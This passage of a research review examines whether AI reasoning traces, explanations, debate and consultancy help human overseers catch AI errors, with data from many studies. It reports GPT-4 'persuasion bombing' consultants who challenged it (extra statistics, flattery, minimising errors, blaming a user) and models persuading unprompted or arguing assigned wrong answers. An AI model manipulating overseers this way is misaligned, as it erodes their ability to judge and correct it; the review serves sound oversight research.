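Many current models reason at length before answering, and developers may show users this reasoning, a summary of it, or an explanation that a model writes afterwards. Palod and colleagues compared all three in the experiment on hard science and maths problems, which came from the entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough to follow an explanation but generally not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers from the model DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every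 correct judgment.

One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, an explanation arguing for the answer, or a two-sided explanation with arguments for and against it. A different DeepSeek model wrote the one-sided and two-sided explanations after R1 had answered, so neither reported how R1 reached its answer.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
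|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw a full reasoning trace accepted almost exactly the same share of wrong answers as people who saw no trace or explanation (54.0% against 54.2%), and many more of the right ones. They were also better than any other group at telling right answers from wrong ones. These results are more favorable to traces than the paper's conclusion, which is that traces, like one-sided explanations, make people accept answers regardless of whether they are correct.

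The result was similar for false trust, which the researchers define as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. False trust was highest, at 47.3%, when people saw no explanation, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% in the other four groups. Palod and colleagues attribute the high figure to participants' limited knowledge, but they assigned people to the five groups at random, so the other groups should have known just as little.

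Two-sided explanations led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. They improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones about as much as full traces did, but barely changed their threshold for accepting an answer. Since half of the answers were right, people shown two-sided explanations and people shown full traces judged the same share correctly, 60.4%.

With a better model, people would no longer be equally accurate with the two formats. If the AI were right 90% of the time and acceptance rates stayed the same, people would be right in about 72% of cases with full traces and about 66% with two-sided explanations, because those with two-sided explanations would reject more right answers. Two-sided explanations would still be safer if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

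The published percentages imply that people accepted about 84% of wrong answers when they found the trace helpful and about 22% when they didn't. They rated 56.5% of the full traces as helpful, the lowest share for any kind of explanation. They gave this rating after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already decided that the answer was wrong. Even so, a developer who used helpfulness ratings to improve traces would be favoring the ones with which people accepted more wrong answers.

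All these comparisons are uncertain. With 25 people in a group, each acceptance rate is based on about 100 judgments, and a difference between two groups has a margin of error of roughly 14 percentage points. The rate of accepted errors was 7.3 points lower with the two-sided explanation, which is well within that margin. d′ was 0.42 higher with full traces, but the data are compatible with a difference of about −0.1 to 0.9. Both calculations treat every judgment as independent, although each person made eight, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

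### When the extra acceptance does harm

The experiments by Kim and colleagues and by Palod and colleagues provide enough data to apply the break-even condition. The table compares each addition with showing the answer alone. It gives the AI accuracy above which the addition improves people's decisions, assuming both kinds of error are equally harmful.

| Added to the bare answer | Change in right answers accepted | Change in wrong answers accepted | Helps if the AI is right more than |
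|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation (Kim and colleagues) | +11.0 points | +4.6 points | 29% of the time |
| Sources (Kim and colleagues) | +6.2 points | −10.0 points | Always helps |
| Explanation for the answer (Palod and colleagues) | +13.6 points | +3.8 points | 22% of the time |
| Summary of the trace (Palod and colleagues) | +5.6 points | −3.2 points | Always helps |
| Full trace (Palod and colleagues) | +14.6 points | −0.2 points | Always helps |
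| Two-sided explanation (Palod and colleagues) | +7.3 points | −7.3 points | Always helps |

On these figures, an ordinary one-sided explanation makes people accept more wrong answers but still improves their decisions overall, even when the AI is right only half the time. At that accuracy, however, the explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than 2.4 times as bad as rejecting a correct one.

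Neither Marusich et al. nor Lane et al. found such an improvement, although their participants also accepted more of the AI's predictions. This may be because their participants were better able to judge the predictions unaided. The people answering trivia questions and exam problems could hardly tell right answers from wrong ones without an explanation, so an explanation could not make their judgment much worse. The people predicting grades had a table of facts about each student and learned from their mistakes, and the screeners could read the whole application, so attending to an explanation instead could have made their judgment worse.

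A breakdown by Palod and colleagues fits this account. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, those who saw only the answer judged it correctly 46.7% of the time, and every kind of explanation raised that figure, to between 51.2% and 58.9%. Among people who said they knew the solution, those who saw only the answer were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 61.5% to 79.2% for the groups that saw explanations. Few participants knew any solutions, so these last percentages could easily change in a larger study. Palta and colleagues similarly found that raters of answers to common-sense questions separated right from wrong best when they saw no rationale.

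*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) used eye tracking to see where people looked when an AI advised them on shift plans. Explanations drew their eyes away from the plan they needed to check, but they accepted no more of the advice and were no more confident than they were without explanations. So a rationale can take the place of checking without making people more likely to accept the advice, at least in a small study where the advice may have been easy to judge.

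The model's paragraph is therefore most likely to harm the flu analyst's decision if she has good information of her own. If she has last week's admission figures but reads the paragraph instead, she gives up a check that might have caught the error. If she has nothing else to go on, she can't lose much by reading it, though she may well end up more confident than she should be.

The AI's answer also accounts for much more over-reliance than its rationale does. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 78.2% of Theta's wrong answers with no explanation, and an explanation raised that by 4.6 points. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, gave people difficult questions on which the AI's advice was always wrong. Across five experiments with 3,132 participants, people with access to the advice almost never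 declined to answer. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without it, and were nearly twice as confident. Rewards for accuracy and penalties for errors reduced the effect but didn't remove it. Removing the rationales but keeping the predictions would therefore leave most of the over-reliance.

### What remains uncertain

In these experiments, rationales tend to increase people's agreement with the AI, usually on wrong answers as well as right ones. The size of the effect on wrong answers is much less certain. The effect was clear for the deceptive explanations in Danry and colleagues' study, but modest or hard to distinguish from chance in most of the others.

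Early summaries of such studies can claim more than the data support. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), Cohen and colleagues first called their paper *The Persuasion Paradox*. When they revised it in August 2026, they dropped the word "persuasion" and reported that differences in how often people recovered from the AI's errors just missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). Their results on law school questions also show that a rationale can help people find errors as well as hide them.

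Participants' expertise may change the result too. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (Zewe, 2026) describes a study of skin cancer diagnosis in which non-experts deferred to wrong AI assistance, while clinicians were more likely to catch the errors. Lane and colleagues, by contrast, found that rationales influenced experts and non-experts about equally. Expertise may have helped less in their study because the experts had no measurement or image to consult when GPT-4 labeled an idea weak.

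The models in these experiments are also old. Lane et al. used GPT-4, Kim et al. and Marusich et al. used GPT-4o, and Palod et al. used DeepSeek R1. Marusich et al. generated new explanations with more recent models, found them similar, and expected people to respond similarly. But newer models make fewer mistakes on easy questions, so a larger share of their remaining errors will be on questions where overseers are least able to notice them.

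None of these experiments compared a fluent rationale with a clumsy one that made the same points. Marusich and colleagues came closest by varying how persuasive the text was meant to be, and they found that neutral prose was enough to affect what people accepted. The other experiments added a whole paragraph, so they introduced its facts, length and apparent competence together. They can show that a rationale changed what people accepted, but not how much of the change came from the quality of the writing.

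## When do rationales help people catch an AI's errors?

The flu analyst could check the model's forecast by making her own from scratch, but then she would hardly need the model. A rationale should help her catch errors if checking it takes much less work than making her own forecast. This idea explains much of the disagreement between experiments, though it fits some tasks much better than others.

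### Easier to check than to solve

Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets people verify the AI's answer. They compare the ideal case to maths problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the dots in a network with three colours so that no two connected dots match. Finding a colouring can mean trying a huge number of combinations, but checking one only means looking at each connection once. Similarly, finding the way out of a maze takes a search, but anyone who has a route can follow it to see whether it crosses a wall.

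An overseer who can check every answer perfectly, and who solves the problem herself whenever the AI is wrong, is right at the rate

accuracy = p + (1 − p)·a,

where p is the AI's accuracy and a is her own accuracy without help. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that chooses among 1,000 labels for an image and is right only 10% of the time. Someone who labels 80% of images correctly alone would reach 82% with this AI, and someone who labels 50% correctly would reach 55%. So even a very poor adviser does no harm if people can check its answers. But the second person still mislabels half of the images on which he rejects the AI's answer.

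Fok and Weld sorted 29 combinations of task and explanation from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's prediction. In the five where it did, people working with the AI outperformed both the AI alone and people alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, showing the AI's predictions and confidence scores without an explanation had the same effect. Because the results were already published when Fok and Weld classified the explanations, hindsight may have influenced which ones they considered checkable.

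On this account, an explanation can be useful for a single decision without being faithful. If someone guesses the answer to a puzzle and then finds a proof, the proof doesn't describe how they reached the answer, but other people can still check it.

Most explanations don't come close to proving that the AI's answer is right. In an example from Fok and Weld, a film review opens by praising the special effects and ends by calling the film terrible. An AI classifies the review as positive and highlights the praise. The highlighted words are positive, so a person who checks only those will agree with the mistake. An AI can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which may lead people to reject the answer.

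Forecasts differ even more from mazes, because the information available beforehand doesn't determine the outcome. If two people with identical loan applications borrow money and only one repays it, no explanation based on the applications could have shown which one would. Similarly, the flu analyst can check the claims in the paragraph, but nothing she reads in December can prove that admissions will peak early.

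Checking a rationale's claims can still be worthwhile. Suppose the overseer can look up and disprove a claim in the rationales for 40% of wrong forecasts and 5% of right ones. With the polished rationale in the earlier example, she accepted 90% of right forecasts and 67% of wrong ones. If she also rejects every forecast with a claim she finds to be false, those rates fall to about 86% and 40%. With a model that is right 75% of the time, the accuracy of her decisions rises from 75.8% to 79.1%.

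### What checking costs

People may skip a check even when one is available. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat this as a choice between strategies with different costs and benefits. A person can accept the AI's answer, which takes no effort, or spend effort on checking it or doing the task alone. In a simplified version of their model, checking is worth the effort if

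(1 − p)·r·V > k.

V is what a right answer is worth to the person, r is the chance that checking a wrong answer will lead to the right one, and k is the effort that checking takes. If the AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer pays 50 cents, checking can earn at most 10 cents per question on average. If the AI is right 98% of the time, checking can earn at most one cent. As AI systems improve, people will therefore have less reason to check rationales unless the rationales become easier to check.

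V is also the value to the overseer, who may not bear the consequences of a mistake. If the analyst's authority runs out of beds, the patients suffer more than she does.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI whose accuracy was usually 80%. Some saw only the AI's chosen exit, while others also saw its route. When the AI was wrong, its route always passed through a wall.

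In the first experiment, showing people a highlighted route through small and medium mazes made no clear difference to how often they accepted wrong exits. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits and chose the right one more often. Following a line through a maze that size is far less work than solving it, whereas a small maze is easy to solve without help.

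The form of the explanation mattered as much as its content. Participants who were given the route as written directions, such as "left, up, right, up", accepted more wrong exits than those who saw it highlighted, and about as many as those who saw no route. The directions contained everything needed to find the error, but following them was too much work.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also made the errors easier to see. In one version, the part of the route beyond the wall changed colour, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong exit. In another experiment, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a right answer paid 50 cents than when it paid one cent. Over-reliance therefore depends at least partly on how much effort checking takes and how much a right answer pays.

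The mazes were an ideal case because every wrong answer came with a visible error that anyone could recognise. A language model can support a wrong answer without any mistake as obvious as walking through a wall. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few types of explanation that are much easier to check than the task itself.

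### Logic questions and visual puzzles

The best evidence that written rationales can work like the highlighted route comes from an experiment in which Cohen and colleagues gave law school questions to 80 people. The table shows the results for all four groups and for two groups from their visual puzzle experiment. The AI was right on 60% of the questions in every group, so the last column uses p = 0.6 in the earlier accuracy formula with the error recovery rate. For the law school questions, the values in that column match the accuracy that Cohen and colleagues measured in each group.

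| Task | Shown with the AI's answer | Right answers accepted | Errors corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic questions | Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Rationale from a language model | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Rationale from human experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic questions | Probability of each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Visual puzzles | Rationale from a language model | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
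| Visual puzzles | Probability of each option | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |

On the logic questions, the language model's rationales raised people's accuracy by 24 points. About 16 points came from accepting more of the AI's right answers, and 8 from correcting more of its errors. The rationales were the only form of support with which people did better than the AI's own 60%. The experiment had no group without AI, so it doesn't show whether people did better with the rationales than they would have alone.

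The rationales covered every answer option, which may explain much of their success. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 for one or two sentences on each of the four options, not just the one it chose, so readers could compare the case for the chosen answer with what the model wrote about the others. Fok and Weld predicted that this kind of comparison would help. If an AI says which of a maze's three exits is nearest, a person can check by comparing the shortest routes to all three. A route to the chosen exit alone wouldn't show that the other two are further away.

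Fok and Weld classified written reasons for law school logic questions as uncheckable, based on the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. But when Cohen and colleagues reused the expert-written reasons from that experiment, people did much better with the language model's rationales than with the experts'. Whether people can check an answer seems to depend on the particular rationale as well as the task.

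These figures are rough because each group had only 20 people. The paper reports identical test statistics for error correction and for accuracy on the logic questions, which looks like a copying mistake. If every answer is treated as independent, the 20-point gain in corrected errors has a margin of error of about 15 points, so the gain is probably real but could be small.

Rationales were less useful for the visual puzzles. In the step-by-step experiment described earlier, they had raised people's confidence on these puzzles but not their accuracy. In the 100-participant experiment shown in the table, people without AI solved 24.6% of the puzzles, and those with AI solved between 53.5% and 60.5%. No type of support was significantly better than the AI's answer alone.

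An early version of the paper suggested that people have to translate a written explanation of a visual puzzle back into shapes and positions, while an argument about a logic question is already in words. This fits the maze results, where written directions did not help. But the logic and visual experiments also used different models and different numbers of answer options. In the visual experiment, each group also saw a different set of puzzles, chosen to keep the AI's accuracy at 60%.

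The early version, *The Persuasion Paradox*, concluded that rationales can make people more confident and more reliant on AI without improving their decisions, and can sometimes make those decisions worse. It applied this conclusion even to the logic questions, because people still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. The current version reports the same results for the logic questions but concludes that the best form of support depends on the task. That conclusion fits the data better, because people who corrected 47.5% of errors missed far fewer than those who saw only the AI's answer.

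### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

Diagnosis is a harder test because doctors often can't confirm an answer from the information they have. In Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output as a standard answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

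Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step argument were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw its standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors assess whether the AI was right.

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also raised its own accuracy from 75% to 80%, or from 15 correct diagnoses out of 20 to 16. Radiologists followed correct diagnoses about 90% of the time, so the extra correct diagnosis could account for up to roughly 4.5 of the 7.2 points.

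Further analyses gave mixed results. The 7.2-point advantage was just statistically significant (p = 0.040), but adjusting for differences between the radiologists, such as experience, reduced it to 7.0 points, which was no longer significant (p = 0.081). The step-by-step format still had an advantage in a model that adjusted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, they found no significant benefit, though this excluded the cases where AI support made the most difference.

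There is little sign that the step-by-step argument helped the radiologists catch more errors. When both the AI's diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, they gave the AI's diagnosis in 30.4% of cases with the step-by-step argument and 30.6% with the standard answer. When the diagnosis was right but the explanation was wrong, they gave it in 94.0% of cases with the step-by-step argument and 81.2% with the standard answer. If the step-by-step argument helped, it was mostly because radiologists accepted more right answers. The AI alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so the radiologists could improve just by accepting more of its answers.

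Listing several diagnoses did not protect radiologists either. They gave the AI's top diagnosis in 80.0% of cases where both that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. A list of five diagnoses can leave out the right one, whereas a logic question comes with a complete set of answers. This may explain why the results differ from those for the logic questions, where the rationales also covered several options. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of diagnoses may make doctors less likely to consider others. GPT-4 also made mistakes on different cases in different formats, so radiologists might have made some of the same mistakes without it.

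### Knowing what the evidence means

A person can confirm everything in a rationale and still not know whether the answer is right. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a harmless mole that an AI classified as melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The explanation included the statement "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Anyone can see from a photo that a mole is lopsided, but it takes training to know how often harmless moles are lopsided too.

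In this study, 623 people without medical training judged whether photos showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 photos, and the AI was right about ten of them. Some saw only its diagnosis and confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the important areas, similar photos, or a rationale written by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. People answered first without the AI and then with it, and the table shows how their accuracy changed.

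| Shown with the AI's diagnosis | Change when the AI was right | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points | +4.8 points |
| Heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points | +5.5 points |
| Similar photos | +10.9 points | −17.0 points | +6.3 points |
| Written rationale | +13.4 points | −21.1 points | +7.7 points |

Compared with the bare diagnosis, the written rationale added 4.8 points when the AI was right and took away 6.5 when it was wrong. By the break-even condition, it helps if

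p × 4.8 > (1 − p) × 6.5,

which means that the AI has to be right more than about 58% of the time. This AI was right 83% of the time, so the rationale helped overall, even though it made people more likely to accept mistakes.

By the same figures, an AI that gives a written rationale helps people do better than they would alone if it is right more than about 61% of the time. If it gives only a diagnosis, the threshold is 63%. So if all mistakes are equally harmful, and people respond in the same way to better and worse AIs, the rationale is the better choice whenever the AI is worth consulting.

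But a person who wrongly dismisses a melanoma may die, while a person who wrongly suspects one may make an unnecessary trip to the doctor. Most of the improvement with AI came from people recognising harmless moles. At this AI's accuracy, the rationale would do more harm than good if the mistakes it caused were more than about 3.7 times as harmful as the ones it prevented.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the version that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026, quotes Xu on why expertise should matter: experts can compare an explanation with what they already know, whereas for less experienced people, the explanation may become part of the evidence that convinces them.

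Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photos, with and without AI advice. Wrong advice made almost no difference to the physicians' accuracy, but they named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases without AI, so wrong advice could hardly have made them less accurate. With AI, they were right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in roughly 79% of cases. They often failed to put the right diagnosis first even when the AI supplied it.

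A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task gives somewhat better evidence for the effect of expertise. Xu and colleagues called participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the AI was right. After adjusting for other differences, the share of deferential participants was about seven percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians. However, this measure partly reflects skill, because a student who ignored the AI but couldn't diagnose the diseases it got wrong would also count as deferential.

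According to Zewe, the physicians did best when they saw only the AI's prediction. Their accuracy improved by about eight points less with a written rationale than with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.268). The data are compatible with anything from a 21-point disadvantage to a 4-point advantage for the rationale. Physicians who saw the rationales were better at judging how likely they were to be right than physicians without AI. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI.

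Specialists can benefit from explanations in their own field. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025) found that 76 dermatologists diagnosed with an average accuracy of 79.9% when they saw only an AI's predictions and 82.7% when the AI also explained them. These figures give equal weight to accuracy on melanomas and on harmless moles. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better and 20 did worse.

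The flu analyst has some relevant expertise. If the model's rationale is that early clusters mean an early peak, she may know of winters when they didn't. But she may know much less about the flu strain the rationale describes, and there she is in much the same position as the people judging moles.

### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

Xu et al. and Zewe both suggest that people make their own judgment before seeing the AI's. This approach has weaker support than making rationales easy to check or giving them to people who know enough to check them.

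In the skin disease experiments, half of the participants gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's, while the other half saw the AI's first and later reconsidered their answers with it hidden. Among people without medical training, the share who were deferential was about eight points higher on average when the AI came first, but the difference was not statistically significant. Among physicians who saw written rationales, the share was 19 points higher. However, the 153 physicians were divided among eight combinations of format and order, with about 19 in each, so 19 points amounts to only three or four people.

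The order made no detectable difference to final accuracy in either group. Judging first also did not fully protect people without medical training. The 21-point drop in accuracy occurred among people who had given their own answer before they saw the AI's wrong diagnosis and rationale.

Committing to an answer can also keep people from accepting good advice. When Cohen and colleagues had people solve visual puzzles before revealing the AI's answer, accuracy rose only from 37.0% to 49.8%, although participants knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time. *To Trust or to Think* tested ways of making people think before relying on an AI, such as having them wait for its explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these methods led people to accept fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones. Spitzer and colleagues cite research on other diagnostic software in which suggestions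 helped doctors more when they saw them before forming a hypothesis.

An overseer who forms an independent judgment can also use it to decide where to look for errors. Suppose the flu analyst is right 65% of the time, the model is right 75% of the time, and they make their mistakes independently. The model is then right about 85% of the time when they agree, but only about 62% of the time when they disagree. If she learns nothing more, she should still accept the model's forecast when they disagree, but those are the cases where her twenty minutes of checking are most likely to uncover a mistake. If she reads the model's forecast and rationale before forming her own view, their agreement tells her much less, because she may have adopted the model's opinion.

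## What happens when the overseer questions the AI or hears both sides argued?

An analyst who doubts the flu forecast can ask the model how old its vaccination figures are, or object that early clusters three winters ago did not lead to a larger outbreak. The replies might reveal a mistake. But each reply is also another rationale, and a language model can write one for any objection, so questioning it may leave her more convinced of a wrong forecast.

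### Consultants who challenged GPT-4

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg and colleagues studied how GPT-4 responded when management consultants questioned its work. According to Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, 72 Boston Consulting Group employees used the model to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the model's replies.

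When consultants questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 usually defended it, at first with more statistics and analysis. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the consultants hadn't asked for this material and that its volume could overwhelm them. If they pressed further, GPT-4 apologized, flattered them and assured them of its effort, but kept the same conclusion. After still more questions, it used a wider mix of claims to credibility, logical arguments and friendly "we" language. In some replies it admitted an error but presented it as minor, and in one it blamed the consultant for not supplying any financial data. The researchers call this "persuasion bombing".

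The logs can't show that the challenges caused the escalation, because nobody randomly assigned consultants to challenge the model or leave it alone. A longer conversation gives a model more chances to use every tactic, and a consultant who finds a reply evasive will keep asking, so the persistent questions may be partly a result of the salesmanship. The model could also use statistics and reassurance to defend a right answer. Measuring the harm would require knowing how often GPT-4 was wrong and how often the consultants then gave in, and Walsh reports neither. Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, puts the number of consultants at 244, so the 72 may be only those who challenged the model.

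Downes (2026) objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. He points out that a business student might also defend an analysis against a professor's criticism. If several brands were reasonable investments, the model made no mistake by sticking to its choice.

Other models have the opposite weakness. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI succumbs to conversational misinformed pressure and argument* reports tests of seven models in which models gave way to mistaken users. For an overseer, a model that always gives way is as unhelpful as one that never does. Suppose a model that is right 75% of the time keeps its answer under questioning in 90% of the cases where it is right and 60% of those where it is wrong. When it keeps its answer, the probability that it is right rises from 75% to 82%. If it kept every answer, or dropped every answer, the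 analyst would learn only what she could check in its replies.

Some evidence suggests that people do not gain much from cross-examining a model. In a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Confirmation bias* and found that on questions of factual knowledge, people were less likely to be right if they exchanged more than one round of messages with the model. People probably talk longer about harder questions, so the extra conversation may not have misled them. But Recchia and colleagues suggest that people did better in the original experiment simply because they answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest.

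### Arguing for right and wrong answers

Researchers can measure the harm directly by choosing which answer the model defends. In the quiz experiment mentioned earlier, Liu and colleagues had 354 people take a ten-question quiz while chatting with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and another 354 take it while chatting with a person. The two-option questions were trivia, illusions and forecasts. The persuader, either Claude or a person, had secret instructions to argue for the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. Quiz takers earned money for right answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose their assigned answer. The quiz takers knew that the advice might not be helpful.

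| Persuader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% | 1.31 | −0.55 |
| Paid human | 85.1% | 35.4% | 1.42 | −0.33 |

The last two columns are calculated from the average rates. Quiz takers told right advice from wrong about equally well with either persuader, but they accepted both more often from Claude. By the break-even condition, replacing the human persuader with Claude would improve their answers only if the advice was right more than about 75% of the time.

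The large difference between the two acceptance rates doesn't mean that true arguments were much more persuasive than false ones. Someone who knows 70% of the answers and ignores the persuader will still be counted as accepting 70% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones.

Claude's influence faded over repeated questions, while the human persuaders' influence did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people discovering that the AI was unreliable. That would be reassuring for an overseer who uses the same model every day, provided she can make the same discovery.

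*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which newer models were more persuasive than even professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The AI's advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After practising with a coaching tool, the experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length. The experiments measured changes in opinion and donations to charity, so they don't show how often the AI talked people into a factual error. But an overseer who questions a model is asking for more information, which seems to be what made these systems persuasive.

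Models also use persuasion without being told to. Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, audited five models in everyday conversations and found persuasive techniques in virtually all of the conversations, mostly appeals to logic and numbers. This definition of persuasion is broad, since a good explanation also appeals to logic and numbers.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that these laboratory results have not translated into real-world persuasion. He also cites *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), which pooled seven earlier studies and found that AI was on average about as persuasive as people. The results depended on the model, the subject and whether the AI held a conversation or sent a single message. Real-world persuasion may be rare because people can easily ignore a chatbot designed to win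 their vote. An overseer is more like the laboratory participants, because her job is to read what the AI writes and decide what to do about it.

### Advisers that are always wrong

If people can learn which advisers to distrust, persuasive models should do less damage over time. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested whether people can learn this. People answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, some advisers argued only for right answers, some only for wrong ones, and some for each half the time. The fifth conversation measured how much people still relied on the adviser.

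When a question has only two possible answers, an adviser who is always wrong is as useful as one who is always right, because anyone who notices the pattern can choose the other answer. Whether people noticed depended on feedback. When they saw the correct answer after each of four conversations, language models that had been right every time went on to persuade them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for models that had been wrong every time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the difference was not reliable.

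People relied heavily on the models from the start and became more sceptical only after seeing that an answer was wrong. In the fourth experiment, which gave feedback, people relied on language models 83% of the time and on human advisers 65% of the time, and a good record increased reliance on the models more than on the humans.

Jones and colleagues also found little sign that the truth is easier to argue for. Advisers were more successful with true answers than with false ones only when people had been very confident in their own answer. When people were unsure, and so most needed advice, the truth had no detectable advantage. The questions may have contributed to this. A pilot group got only 47% of them right, so the false answers often looked more natural than the true ones, as in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues. The first experiment also had only 123 participants, too few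 to rule out a modest advantage for the truth.

The flu analyst learns the outcome only once a year, in January. If she also uses the model for weekly forecasts of admissions, she can score those within days and build the record she needs, but only for that kind of question.

### Adding an opponent

Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do call a conversation with one adviser "consultancy". In the usual experiment it works as follows:

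1. The experimenter assigns the consultant one of two answers, and it is the right one half of the time.
2. The consultant argues for that answer.
3. The judge, who is the overseer in this set-up, asks questions, and the consultant replies. This usually goes on for about three rounds.
4. The judge chooses an answer.

Debate adds an opponent:

1. The experimenter assigns the two answers to two debaters, often copies of the same model. The judge doesn't know which debater has the right one.
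2. Each debater argues for its answer.
3. In later rounds, each debater also responds to what the other has written. In some experiments the judge can question them.
4. The judge decides who is right.

Many researchers have both debaters write each round at the same time. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) found that when the debaters took turns, an AI judge favoured whichever one wrote second.

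Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate in 2018 on the assumption that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. Suppose a wrong flu forecast comes with 20 factual claims, one of them false, and an analyst needs five minutes to check each one. In twenty minutes she can check four, so she has a one in five chance of finding the false one. If an opposing debater points it out, she can confirm the error in five minutes. When the forecast is right, the opponent will dispute a true claim, and she can verify the claim in five minutes.

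Debate can therefore make a rationale easier to check, which is also why the highlighted routes helped in the maze experiments. The two-sided explanations that Palod and colleagues tested also included a case against the answer, but both cases were in a single text, so neither side could reply to the other. An opponent helps less when the dispute is about judgment. If one debater argues that early clusters point to an early peak and the other argues that they don't, the analyst has two fluent arguments and can't look up which is right.

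Carro and colleagues (2025) found some support for the assumption behind debate. They first recorded which side each of four models consistently took on moral dilemmas and other matters of opinion, then had the models argue about these questions in front of an AI judge. The models were more persuasive when they defended their usual side. Yet when another AI compared the arguments in pairs, it gave higher marks to those written against the models' usual position, particularly for clarity and relevance, so the better-written arguments did not always win.

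### How debate came to look promising

In early experiments on reading comprehension, the debaters could see a story and the judge could not. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters in this setup. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges more, and making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy.

In consultancy, persuasive skill had the opposite effect. According to Recchia and colleagues, judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments agreed more often with stronger consultants, and their accuracy fell. When a consultant is right half the time, accuracy is (1 + h − f)/2, so a fall means that acceptance of wrong answers (f) rose by more than acceptance of right ones (h).

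Later work has been less favourable to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the field and reports that judges who can see the same information as the debaters don't consistently do better with a debate than by answering directly. Another experiment found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling which answer is right. Hiding a story from the judge guarantees that they are. But the flu analyst may have the same public data as the model, in which case a debate can help her only if the model understands the data better than she does.

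### Debates in front of human judges

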